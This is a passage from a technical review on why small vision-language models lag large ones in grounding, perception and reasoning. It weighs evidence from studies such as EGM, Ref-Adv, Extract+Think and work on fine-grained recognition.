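MMMU Pro is a harder version of MMMU, while MathVision and MathVista consist of mathematics problems with figures. On MMMU, the borrowed reasoner recovers 8.7 of the 14.3 points that separate the 7B model from GPT-4o. It recovers 9.3 of 16.9 points on MMMU Pro and 3.2 of 9.0 on MathVision. On MathVista, the gap was only half a point. Reasoning therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the gap on the two college-level tests and about a third on MathVision. The rest of the gap includes both weaker perception and information the two models fail to convey to each other, so it somewhat overstates the perception problem.

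In one recovered case, the task was to identify a plant from a botanical drawing. The 7B model described long, narrow leaves and answered that the plant belonged to the grass family. GPT-4, working only from the small model's description, used the detail that the plant looked semi-aquatic to correctly choose the sedge family. The small model lacked the botanical knowledge to use that detail.

We learn less about small models from the paper's best results. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 12,145 simulated conversations and paired it with DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, the pair beat GPT-4o on three of the four tests. The pair scored 48.5% on MathVision, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6% without the image, far above the 7B model's 27.4% with it, so most of the pair's score depended little on the small model's vision.

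### Where small models fail at grounding

Prism and Be My Eyes used questions with text answers. For grounding, the main statement of this view is EGM, a study by Zhan and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities. EGM starts from the observation that the vision encoder changes little between small and large models, then examines what kind of description a small model gets wrong.

Zhan and colleagues collected cases from the RefCOCO tests in which the 8B model of InternVL3 drew a box with an IoU below 0.5. They sent each one to a proprietary model with the true box drawn in green and the wrong one in red, and asked it to assign one of five causes. The "complex prompt" category covers descriptions with spatial relations, ordinal numbers, comparisons or combined conditions, in images with several similar objects. The "ambiguous image" category covers simple descriptions of images with very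 similar objects. Three judges gave these shares of failures, in percent:

| Judge | Complex prompt | Ambiguous image | Small object | Error in the reference box or phrase | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.8 | 35.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.8 | 21.7 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.8 | 17.9 | 0.2 | 27.6 | 7.5 |

The examples make this diagnosis plausible. When asked for an empty chair next to a man, the 8B model boxed a chair that was neither empty nor next to a man. When asked for the "second P from the closest to us", it boxed the third. In such cases the model found the right kind of object but picked the wrong one, apparently because it didn't apply the whole description.

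Zhan and colleagues then ran larger models on the failures they had attributed to complex prompts. A model they label 32B solved 29.9% of them, and the 78B model solved 42.6%. They took this as evidence that the problem lessens as the language backbone grows.

### Problems with the diagnosis

The 8B model scores zero on this set of questions because Zhan and colleagues chose only questions it had answered wrong. Any other model, even a worse one, will score above zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.8% on the full RefCOCO tests, far below the 8B model's 89.6%, and still solved 22.1% of the selected questions.

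A rough calculation shows how much the selection can exaggerate the larger model's advantage. At the reported averages of 89.6% and 91.4%, the 8B model fails 104 of 1,000 typical test items and the 78B model fails 86. If the 78B model solves 42.6% of all the 8B model's failures, it gets 44 of the 104 right and still fails 60. Its other 26 failures must be items that the 8B model got right. The net gain is therefore 18 items, less than half of the 44 it gains on the 8B model's failures alone.

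The size comparison has another flaw that is central to the argument, because the larger models may also have larger vision encoders. The developers' release page (InternVL, 2025) lists InternVL3 models with 1, 2, 8, 9, 14, 38 and 78 billion parameters, but no 32B model. The 32B label probably gives the size of the 38B model's language backbone, which leaves about 6 billion parameters for everything else. In the next generation, Wang and colleagues gave the 38B model a vision encoder about 18 times as large as the 8B model's. If InternVL3 follows the same pattern, as its parameter totals suggest, the larger models' better scores could come from better vision, better language or both.

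The judges' disagreement about faulty references is also worrying. GPT-4 attributed 0.6% of the failures to them, and Gemini 3 Pro attributed 27.6%. A manual check suggests Gemini was closer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, found errors in 14% of the items in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg, the three sets Zhan and colleagues used. The errors include typos, phrases that don't match their object and inaccurate boxes.

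Chen and colleagues then removed the faulty items and scored several models again. CogVLM-Grounding's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.6% on RefCOCO and from 88.6% to 91.4% on RefCOCO+. Those scores imply that about 38% of its original failures on RefCOCO and 43% on RefCOCO+ were on faulty items, though it would have failed some of these even with a correct label. On RefCOCOg the share was about 22%.

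Complex prompts still account for most failures after we exclude those that each judge attributed to faulty references (63% according to GPT-4, 55% according to GPT-5 and 65% according to Gemini 3 Pro). A bigger problem is that the category describes the question rather than the mistake. A model can fail on the RefCOCO phrase "boy touching light bat" because it loses the condition about touching or because it can't tell which bat is lighter, and both failures would count as complex prompts. The judges also looked only at failures, so we don't know how many of the descriptions that the 8B model handled correctly were just as complex.

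RefCOCO is a poor place to look for failures of language understanding. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the words in its phrases, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B still found the right object 82.8% of the time, down from 92.7%. When they replaced every phrase with "the one", it still did so 35.1% of the time.

### Teaching a small model to reason before it answers

If complicated descriptions are the problem, a small model might overcome it by first reasoning through the description in writing, as Zhan and colleagues propose. A small model generates tokens so quickly that it can write several sentences of reasoning and still finish before a large model that outputs only a bounding box.

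The dataset started with 575,208 examples from the RefCOCO training data. A proprietary model received each image with the true box marked and wrote one or two sentences on how to find the object from the phrase, without mentioning the box. For "vase with handle", the explanation describes the feature that distinguishes that vase from the others. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the small model to write such an explanation before its answer. Most proprietary models are poor at drawing boxes, but this one only had to explain a box it was given.

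For the next stage, reinforcement learning, Zhan and colleagues selected items that the small model failed but a much larger one, InternVL3.5 at 241 billion parameters, solved. This also removed many of the faulty references, since the larger model usually fails on those too. They added an equal number of items that the small model already solved, so that it would not get worse at easy ones. For the 8B Qwen3-VL, this gave 83,989 examples.

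In this stage the model answers each question 16 times, and each answer earns a reward:

*reward* = 0.5 × IoU + 0.5 × *success*

Here *success* is 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The box from the first section that was 50 pixels off had an IoU of 0.6, so it would score 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The box that was 100 pixels off had an IoU of 0.33 and would score only 0.17. The IoU term rewards tightening a box that already passes, and the success term adds a large bonus for passing the threshold.

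The training method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.17 and 0.17, the average is about 0.48, so the first two score +1 and the last two score −1. Training then makes the tokens of the first two answers more likely and those of the last two less likely. A cap on the size of each update and, for the Qwen models, a small penalty for moving away from the starting model keep the changes gradual.

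The results on the RefCOCO tests are strong, in percent of boxes with an IoU above 0.5:

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Same, with written reasoning blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 83.6 | 89.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 87.2 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 87.8 | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| InternVL3 1B | 81.6 | 86.8 | 83.6 |
| InternVL3 2B | 86.7 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 89.6 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

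The untrained 235B Qwen3-VL scored 90.5%, and the trained 4B and 8B models both beat it. The 8B model was also 5.9 times faster than the 235B model, taking 737 milliseconds per item against 4,320. Zhan and colleagues summarise the result as "91.4 IoU", but the figure is the average success rate over eight test splits, not an average overlap. In the InternVL family, the trained 8B model scored slightly lower than the untrained 78B model, 90.7% against 91.4%.

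This is no longer a zero-shot comparison, because the small models had trained on RefCOCO's training set, with reinforcement learning targeting the items that a large model could solve and they could not. The 235B model's general training had also included RefCOCO, but it did not get this extra round. The small models may have learned patterns specific to the dataset, such as which object its annotators tend to describe, as well as better reasoning.

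The last column of the table is the best test of whether reasoning explains the gains. Zhan and colleagues made the trained models answer with only a box, without writing out any reasoning. The 2B Qwen model kept 5.1 of its 6.0 points of improvement and the 4B kept 3.5 of its 3.8, so most of their benefit came from the training itself rather than from reasoning at test time. The 8B Qwen model and the InternVL models lost most or all of their gains, as the language view predicts. But the models were never trained to answer without reasoning, which may account for part of that loss.

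The same method worked on a second task, in which the model must draw a box around a whole object, including the part hidden behind something else. Separate training raised the 8B InternVL3's score from 62.0% to 73.5%. Before training, the 78B model scored 51.0%, below the 1B model's 56.9%, so a larger language backbone did not help with this unfamiliar kind of request.

### Reasoning without training on the task

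Ref-Adv gives cleaner evidence for the language view because it compares released models without fine-tuning them. Dong and colleagues designed it to penalize shortcuts. They took photographs with several objects of the same kind, had GPT-4o find the two most alike, and composed a description with just enough detail to tell them apart. They kept a description only if three annotators agreed that it was correct and unambiguous and that the image contained a near match. Fewer than one in five of the machine-written descriptions passed. About a fifth of the final descriptions contain a negation.

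Qwen3-VL comes in an ordinary version and a version trained to reason at length. On the 1,142 public test cases, their success rates were:

| Size | Ordinary version | Thinking version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.5 | 44.4 | 20.9 |
| 4B | 41.9 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| 8B | 47.2 | 59.5 | 12.3 |
| 30B (3B active) | 44.0 | 64.1 | 20.1 |
| 32B | 53.4 | 65.6 | 12.2 |
| 235B (22B active) | 57.3 | 67.1 | 9.8 |

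The smallest models gain the most from thinking, and the mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters gains about as much as the 2B model. The gap between the 2B and 235B models shrinks from 34 points to 23, and the thinking version of the 4B model does as well as the ordinary 235B. The thinking and ordinary versions have the same design and encoder size, so the 2B model's image vectors probably already held the information needed for many of the cases that its ordinary version failed.

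Asking the ordinary 2B model to reason before answering raised its score by only 1.7 points. The ability to benefit from written reasoning therefore comes from training, and the thinking versions differ from the ordinary ones in more than the length of their answers. That training did not improve grounding in general, since Zhan and colleagues found that the thinking versions at 2B, 4B and 8B did slightly worse than the ordinary ones on RefCOCO.

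GroundingME's results were less encouraging because thinking mode helped the 32B model more than the 8B. Its targets are often tiny or hidden, and reasoning about a description does not help a model that has not picked out the object. Even on Ref-Adv, the smallest thinking model trails the largest by 23 points. Dong and colleagues traced failures in the written reasoning to both misread descriptions and mistakes about what the image shows.

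### Choosing a route

*Structure over Reasoning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on longer chains of decisions. Qwen3-VL 4B guided a simulated robot through buildings it had not visited, following written instructions. An episode counts as a success if the robot stops within three metres of the goal.

In their system, the model only rates twelve views around the robot at each step, from 0 to 4, for how likely the goal is to lie in that direction, and votes on whether to stop. Ordinary software stores the ratings on a map, chooses the next move and checks each vote to stop against the ratings from earlier positions. With instructions that describe a route, the system succeeded in 36.2% of episodes, compared with 27.1% for the best of four existing methods that let the same 4B model choose every move.

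The model does make one suggestion about the route. It receives the instruction, the distance walked so far and a numbered list of unexplored openings, each with a direction, a distance and a short caption, and it picks the opening the route most likely follows. This query contains no image, so it tests reasoning over text. The openings were ranked by true distance to the goal, on a scale where 0 is the best and random picks would rank at 0.5. The model's median rank was between 0.44 and 0.48. However, the same 4B model wrote the captions, so a bad pick could come from a poor caption even if the reasoning was sound.

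Li, Zhao and colleagues then tried thirteen ways of giving the model more of the job. They measured each over three runs against a version of their system with a longer step limit, which succeeded in 42.1% of episodes. Eleven changed the success rate by between −4.5 and +1.4 points, within the 7 points by which two identical runs can differ. The other two clearly lowered it: splitting the instruction into sub-goals by 12.3 points, and doubling the space for written reasoning about the route by 10.2. The longer step limit made the model answer the route question more often (76% of the time instead of 49%), but its choices were no better, so the robot followed more bad advice.

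In EGM and Ref-Adv, more written reasoning helped small models match a description to an object in a single picture, but it did not help this model plan a path through a building.

Some of the model's failures did not come from poor reasoning. Its distance estimates barely changed with the view, and when asked to box the goal, it usually boxed an object of the right kind but not the particular one in the instruction. Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested only the 4B model, so the study doesn't show whether a larger model in the same role would have done better.

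## The view that a smaller language backbone also sees less

Two models that receive the same image vectors from a vision encoder may not see equally well, because the language backbone has to find the vectors that matter for the question and extract the relevant detail from them. On this view, a small backbone does that poorly, so a small model loses part of the picture before any reasoning starts. The main evidence comes from a study by Endo and Yeung-Levy, which appeared in November 2025 and then at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

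### Shrinking only the backbone

Endo and Yeung-Levy's four research models, introduced in the first section, share training data and a type of vision encoder (SigLIP) but have Qwen3 backbones of 8B, 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B parameters. They treat the visual input as fixed across the four models, which is only approximately true. After the connector stage, they trained all of each model's parameters together, so the encoders could become different from one another despite starting out the same.

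The first experiment mostly used training sets that come with their own tests, so the models had practised every task. Going from the 8B backbone to the 0.6B one lowered scores modestly on most tasks, but much more on those that depend heavily on vision. Scores fell by 48% on grounding and by 38% on NIGHTS, a test in which the model judges which of two images looks more like a third. They changed little on some tasks, including ScienceQA (school science questions) and GQA (general questions about photographs).

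Endo and Yeung-Levy do not state whether these percentages are relative drops or percentage points. They are probably relative, because the paper's other percentages are. For example, it describes a rise from 71.1 to 80.3 as 12.9%, and it gives accuracy losses elsewhere as decimals, such as 0.15. The loss is large either way. A model that boxed 80% of objects correctly would fall to 42% if the 48% drop is relative, and to 32% if it is in percentage points.

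"Changed little" is also relative to grounding. On multiple-choice versions of the same tests, the ScienceQA score fell from 76.2% with the 1.7B model to 67.9% with the 0.6B model, a noticeable loss for a single step down in size.

Endo and Yeung-Levy then checked whether the pattern held across all their tasks. They measured how much each task depends on the image by comparing the 8B model's score with and without it. The more a task depended on the image, the more its score fell with a smaller backbone, in a roughly linear trend. Part of that trend comes from the measurement itself. If a model scores 80% with the image and 70% without it, a small model that uses images poorly can still answer many of the questions from the text alone. Scores can fall much further on a task that can't be done without the image.

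ImageNet, in which the model names the main object in a photograph, was an exception to the trend. The 8B model scored near zero without the image, yet the 0.6B model did very well with it. Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest this is because naming one object is perceptually simple and ImageNet made up a large share of the training data.

### Testing the two stages separately

Tasks that depend on looking can also require reasoning, so these drops alone don't show that small backbones see less. Endo and Yeung-Levy therefore adapted Prism's two-stage test. They had Qwen3-8B write one request per question, rather than letting each reasoning model write its own, so every describing model received the same request regardless of the size of the model in either stage.

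In one example, the image shows a collection of 3D shapes, and the question is how many objects remain after subtracting all tiny shiny balls and all purple objects. The describing model received a request to pay attention to the number of objects, of tiny shiny balls and of purple objects. It described three tiny balls, two matte and one shiny. The reasoning model, which never saw the image, started from ten objects, subtracted one shiny ball and one purple object, and answered eight.

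The describing models were the four from the first experiment, and the reasoning models were text-only Qwen3 models of the same sizes. Shrinking only the describing model from 8B to 0.6B lowered accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points on the training tasks and 7 points on MMStar, which was not one of them. Shrinking only the reasoning model lowered accuracy by an average of 11 and 6 points, most likely on the training tasks and MMStar respectively. The describing model's size therefore mattered about as much as the reasoning model's.

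The size of the describing model mattered even in the parts of MMStar that target reasoning. On logical reasoning questions, for instance, shrinking the describing model hurt performance at least as much as shrinking the reasoning model. The exception was mathematics, where shrinking the describing model had little effect. This fits the MathVision result from the previous section, where a text-only reasoner did well without the image.

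The effect also appears in released models. Endo and Yeung-Levy put two families into the describing role, choosing pairs of sizes that share a type of vision encoder, and measured the loss on MMStar:

| Describing model | Change in backbone size | Loss on MMStar (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own models | 8B to 1.7B | 3.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8B to 2B | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B to 4B | 5.3 |

Gemma 3 shows the biggest loss for the smallest reduction in size. But its 4B model trained on a third as many tokens as its 12B model, so size is not the only difference in that row.

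Endo and Yeung-Levy excluded grounding and ImageNet from the two-stage test as purely perceptual, although grounding had the largest drop in the first experiment. The 48% drop and the 0.15 loss therefore describe different tasks, and the claim that small backbones ground poorly because they perceive poorly assumes that grounding involves no reasoning. That assumption is hard to accept for grounding in general, because the descriptions in GroundingME and Ref-Adv contain chains of relations.

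### Why Prism found a smaller effect

Prism's own system paired a describing model that had a 1.8B backbone with reasoning models as large as 70B. That design makes sense only if describing an image takes much less language capacity than reasoning about it. But shrinking the describing model caused a loss of 0.15, compared with 0.11 from shrinking the reasoning model, which contradicts that assumption.

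Some of the disagreement comes from the range of model sizes. Prism's controlled comparison covered a fourfold difference, from 7B to 1.8B, while Endo and Yeung-Levy covered a thirteenfold difference, down to 0.6B. When Endo and Yeung-Levy ran Prism's two describing models on their familiar tasks with a 70B reasoner, the 7B model scored 78.3% and the 1.8B model 75.4%, still a small gap.

Training is probably a larger part of the explanation. Prism's describing models were trained mainly to describe images, while Endo and Yeung-Levy's were trained to answer questions, often in a word or two. Endo and Yeung-Levy repeated their test using LLaVA-OneVision models with 7B and 0.5B backbones as describers. These models had been trained extensively on captions, and shrinking the backbone reduced their performance less on familiar tasks.

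The two-stage test is a flawed measure of perception because it counts anything missing from the description as something the model failed to see. The 1.7B model scored 76.8% when it answered the familiar questions directly, but the score fell to 69.4% when it described the image and a larger 4B model answered. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the score fell from 83.4% to 59.4%. The 1.7B model could evidently read much of that text but left it out of its descriptions.

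For example, one question was how many people in a picture were playing guitar, and the correct answer was three. The description mentioned two guitarists and a third musician "also playing an instrument", so the reasoning model answered two. The describing model may have missed the third guitar, or seen it and not named it, and the test doesn't separate these cases. The 0.15 loss therefore combines weaker perception with weaker description, which is a language skill.

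### A limit on the number of skills

Visual instruction tuning covers varied tasks. Reading a book cover, judging which of two images resembles a third and finding a catcher on a baseball field call for different ways of pulling information out of an image. Endo and Yeung-Levy hypothesize that a small backbone can learn fewer of these skills from the same training, which would explain why it extracts less even though all four models start from the same encoder.

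The idea comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tries to explain why average error falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. In this account, knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and a network has either learned a given unit or not. (The name is unrelated to quantization in the sense of storing a model's parameters at lower precision.) Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most often useful ones first.

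Suppose the quanta are ranked by how often they are useful, and the *k*-th is needed on a share of examples proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A model that has learned only the first *n* fails on the examples that need any later one. The shares of those examples add up to an error proportional to 1/*n*^α, on top of a floor that no model can get below. If every quantum takes up *C* parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* of them, so its error above the floor is proportional to 1/*N*^α. This is the smooth curve that researchers observe.

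Suppose each quantum, or skill, takes up a million parameters (an invented figure). An 8B backbone would have room for 8,000 and a 0.6B backbone for 600. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for a family of language models, which would make the small model's error above the floor only 24% higher than the large one's. But the small model would lack 7,400 of the large model's skills, and its performance would collapse on any task that depends on one of them. Endo and Yeung-Levy found a similar pattern, with modest losses on most tasks and severe losses on a few.

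Training data also limits which quanta a network can learn. If a network must see a quantum used in some minimum number of training examples before learning it, it won't learn the rarest ones, however large it is. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which extends the model, concludes that parameters and unique data jointly limit the number of quanta learned, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much data there is.

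Michaud and colleagues observed the behaviour they predicted in an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly from most to least common. Each puzzle went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, while the average error declined smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less well. For most words the models had to predict, error fell gradually over several model sizes, which the theory can explain only if many quanta contribute to each prediction. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also note that larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data in practice, which their theory does not account for.

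If the 0.6B backbone lacks the capacity to learn more skills, extra training data won't help it much. If it has the capacity but learns more slowly, more data should help a great deal. Endo and Yeung-Levy's first experiment held the data fixed, so its results are consistent with both explanations.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent and that the quanta researchers extract from real models often match no recognisable skill. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), some researchers instead find that broad training teaches prerequisites for narrower skills. If visual skills build on one another in this way, training on varied tasks could help a small model rather than overload it.

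### Visual extraction tuning

If variety is the problem, making the visual task more uniform should help. Endo and Yeung-Levy first trained their describing models on 950,000 captioned images, so the task was the same in every example. This reduced the effect of shrinking the backbone. At 0.6B and 1.7B, the caption-trained describer with an 8B reasoner did better than the ordinary instruction-tuned model answering alone.

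A general caption may leave out the one detail a question needs, and captioning doesn't teach a model about specialised images. Endo and Yeung-Levy's solution, visual extraction tuning, turns ordinary question-and-answer examples into description tasks.

Endo and Yeung-Levy give the example of a photograph of a skier with three questions, about the colour of the snow (white), what the person is doing (skiing) and the colour of the headwear (red). Qwen3-VL 8B first rewrites each question and answer as a statement, then writes a detailed description of the image that includes the statements. In the resulting training example, the prompt is to describe the image with particular attention to the snow, the action and the headwear, and the small model learns to produce the detailed description. Endo and Yeung-Levy made 382,000 such examples from the training data for their test tasks.

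With an 8B reasoning model answering the questions, the accuracies in percent were:

| Describing model | Training | Familiar tasks | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Captions only | 77.6 | 40.4 |
| 0.6B | Captions, then extraction | 82.8 | 44.0 |
| 1.7B | Captions only | 80.3 | 44.4 |
| 1.7B | Captions, then extraction | 84.4 | 49.0 |

The 0.6B describer with extraction tuning beats the 1.7B one without it on familiar tasks and nearly matches it on MMStar. The tuning therefore made up for most of a nearly threefold difference in backbone size.

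### Extract+Think

Endo and Yeung-Levy's final system, Extract+Think, adds a thinking mode to the reasoning stage. They limited the written reasoning to 4,096 tokens and blocked words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to start another round of self-checking. Thinking improved MMStar scores for every size of reasoner. On familiar tasks, it helped the 1.7B and 4B reasoners but barely changed results for the 0.6B and 8B ones.

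They built two versions, each with a reasoner larger than its describer, and compared them with other systems:

| System | Backbone size | Visual training examples | Familiar tasks | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.6B | 1.0M | 65.9 | 37.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 1.7B | 1.0M | 76.8 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B | 8.8M | 71.1 | 39.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.5B | 64M | 83.2 | 48.2 |
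| Prism | 7B + 70B | 1.9M | 78.3 | 45.7 |
| Extract+Think, extraction data only | 0.6B + 1.7B | 0.4M | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| Extract+Think | 0.6B + 1.7B | 2.4M | 80.3 | 46.6 |
| Extract+Think | 1.7B + 4B | 2.4M | 85.3 | 52.6 |

The smaller version slightly outperforms Prism's larger system, though its describing model is about 12 times smaller and its reasoning model is 41 times smaller. The version trained only on extraction data used 0.4 million examples and beat the 1.7B model trained directly on a million examples.

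InternVL2.5, however, uses a single 0.5B backbone and does better on both measures than the smaller version of Extract+Think, which has 2.3 billion backbone parameters in total and takes longer because it writes out a description before reasoning. InternVL2.5 was trained on about 27 times as many visual examples. With enough data, a very small backbone can therefore learn to use images fairly well through ordinary training, which is evidence against a strict limit at that size.

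InternVL2.5's lead on the familiar tasks comes entirely from one of the six tests, ScienceQA, where it scored 89.8% and the smaller Extract+Think scored 72.2%. Both average 81.9% on the other five. On the part of MMStar that tests fine-grained perception, Extract+Think leads by 41.7% to 38.8%, but it is 11 points behind on science and technology questions. Extract+Think's perception doesn't seem worse than InternVL2.5's, and the difference may come from what InternVL2.5 learned about science from its much larger training set.

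Caution is also needed with the scores on familiar tasks, because these six tests come from the same collections as Endo and Yeung-Levy's training data, including the extraction examples. MMStar is the only test in the table on unfamiliar material, and its scores are much lower.

### Which results bear on the skill hypothesis

The ImageNet exception fits the hypothesis well, since even a small model should acquire a skill that comes up constantly in training. The improvement from captions also fits well, since captions replace many kinds of request with one. The smaller losses with LLaVA-OneVision describers are further evidence for the hypothesis.

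None of these results tests the hypothesis directly. Endo and Yeung-Levy did not vary the number of tasks in training, so they could not measure whether a small backbone learns each task less well as more are added. Extraction tuning also gave the describing models more data, more practice at writing descriptions, and examples written by a stronger model that had been told the correct answers. Any of these could raise scores without relieving a limit on the number of skills.

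Under the hypothesis, extraction tuning should also help a smaller backbone more. On familiar tasks, the gain was slightly larger at 0.6B (5.2 points) than at 1.7B (4.1 points), but on MMStar it was smaller (3.6 points versus 4.6). Endo and Yeung-Levy leave larger backbones to future work. A more direct experiment would hold the number of grounding examples fixed, train a 0.6B backbone with and without twenty other tasks, and compare the two grounding scores.

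The gains from splitting the work also fit a slightly different explanation. *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) argues that grounding and reasoning get worse together as a backbone shrinks because both depend on the same weights. It proposes a more radical split than Extract+Think. Separate vision modules analyse the image, ordinary software converts their output to text, and a text-only language model answers from that text, so none of its capacity goes to vision. If this explanation is right, seeing and reasoning would compete for capacity even in a model that had to learn only one visual task.

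### What a language model learns about images from text

Before visual training, a language backbone has learned a good deal from text alone about what things look like and how they are arranged. Some language models can write code that draws a recognisable scene. A larger backbone may have more of this knowledge.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this by training language models from scratch at 340 million, 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on different amounts of web text, from none to 100 billion tokens. They then gave every model the same vision encoder and visual training, and tested it on 16 benchmarks in four groups.

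Performance on general questions about photographs and on knowledge questions improved steadily with both model size and the amount of text. Performance on reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of text. On spatial questions, counting and visual puzzles, the small models stopped improving early as the text increased while the largest kept improving, so more text could not make up for a small backbone.

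The result for text and charts supports Endo and Yeung-Levy, because reading a chart is largely perception and the size of the language model made a big difference to it. Han and colleagues' other experiments, which varied the text their 3B model was trained on before any visual training, complicate this conclusion. Visual reasoning improved steadily as the share of text about code, mathematics and science rose to about three quarters. Text describing the visual world also helped, but a small amount was enough. No kind of text helped perception as clearly, though general web text did best. Its advantage was clearest for objects covering up to 60% of the image and shrank for larger ones, but the test did not separate out targets as small as those in GroundingME, where the median target covers 1% of the image.

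They conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from what the language model learned from text, while perception depends more on the vision encoder and on visual instruction tuning. Removing the perception examples from the tuning data caused the largest drops on reading and general questions, while removing the reasoning examples did less damage. But the full dataset contained 1.8 million perception examples and 0.6 million reasoning ones, so removing the perception examples also took away three times as much data. Their findings are compatible with Endo and Yeung-Levy's if the visual examples determine what a model learns, and how well it learns from them depends on the size of its backbone.

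Perception probably does not keep improving as backbones grow much larger. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes adding vision to finished text-only models by training only an adapter of about 50 million parameters. Perception of single images stopped improving early as the language models grew. The models could not compare images, a task the training data did not cover, at any size, even at 743 billion parameters. If the same holds for ordinary vision-language models, a weak backbone limits perception mainly in small models.

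In released models, backbone size and the number of visual tokens both affect scores. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula to the scores of 26 InternVL and Qwen models, with backbones from 1B to 72B, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. The two families gained about equally from a larger backbone but very differently from more visual tokens. Developers can therefore also try to improve a small model's vision by giving it more visual tokens, but how much this helps depends on the model family.

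## The view that training data, more than size, sets the limit

On this view, small models fail zero-shot tests mostly where their training data lacked the right examples, and better data would recover much of the lost performance. The 8B Qwen3-VL fits this view, since it rejected none of the false descriptions in GroundingME until Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of that kind. The strong results of InternVL2.5, whose 0.5B backbone learned from 64 million visual examples, fit it too.

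If this view is right, models of the same size should score very differently when their training differs, and a larger model trained on the same data should share most of a smaller one's weaknesses. There is good evidence for the first prediction, but the second holds up less well.

### Naming flowers, pets and dishes

Fine-grained recognition means telling similar categories apart, such as two breeds of dog. It suits this question because a model can hardly name a flower species that was absent from its training data. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on four collections of photographs: ImageNet, flower species, pet breeds and dishes. Each question offered five names. The four wrong names were the ones a separate image-matching model rated most plausible for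 the photograph.

Models that did equally well on general visual questions often differed widely on fine-grained recognition. CogVLM and the 13B LLaVA-NeXT both averaged about 48% on general tests, but on fine-grained recognition CogVLM scored 77.3% and LLaVA-NeXT scored 58.1%.

To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 at 7B and improved it one component at a time, keeping each earlier change. The general score below is the average of the scores on MMMU, MMStar and MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning. All figures are percentages.

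| Change, added to those above it | Fine-grained | General |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with no training on captions | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Train the connector on captioned images | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Replace the Vicuna language model with Qwen2 | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Replace the CLIP vision encoder with DFN-CLIP | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Train the language model on the captions as well | 73.4 | 49.9 |

Each change added about 5 points to the fine-grained score. On general questions, the new language model added 7.1 of the 10.6 points gained, and the last two changes together added only 1.6. Better vision and more learning from captions therefore mainly helped the model name things, while a better language model improved both scores.

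The even split of the fine-grained gains depends on the order of the changes. In another run, Ghosh and colleagues switched to Qwen2 before any caption training, which raised the fine-grained score from 52.8% to 61.4% and the general score from 39.3% to 48.6%. Training the connector on captions then added only 1.6 points to the fine-grained score and slightly lowered the general one. The language model was probably the biggest single contributor to both scores. But Ghosh and colleagues never varied size. Both language models have 7 billion parameters, so they differ in how their developers trained and designed them.

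The last two rows of the table used the same captions. They differ only in that the language model also trained on the captions in the last row, after a warm-up in which only the connector did. The benefit of a better encoder also depended on caption data. Without any caption training, switching to DFN-CLIP lowered the general score by 2.5 points on average.

Even the best version was far behind Qwen2-VL 7B, which uses the same type of encoder and language model. When Ghosh and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL's pretrained model the same visual instruction tuning as their own, it scored 85.5%, leaving a 12-point gap that the tuning doesn't explain. They attribute most of this gap to the scale of pretraining. Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many as the roughly 200 million in the table's captions. Ghosh and colleagues did not have the computing power to test this explanation,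 and the two models also differ in architecture.

The results on individual test sets make their explanation more plausible. The gap is 19 points on flowers and 20 on pets, but only about 5 each on ImageNet and dishes. Names of species and breeds are presumably rarer in captions than names of everyday objects and food, so the training data would have to be far larger to include them often enough. But the gap on general questions is also 11 points, so Qwen2-VL's pretraining helped with much more than rare names.

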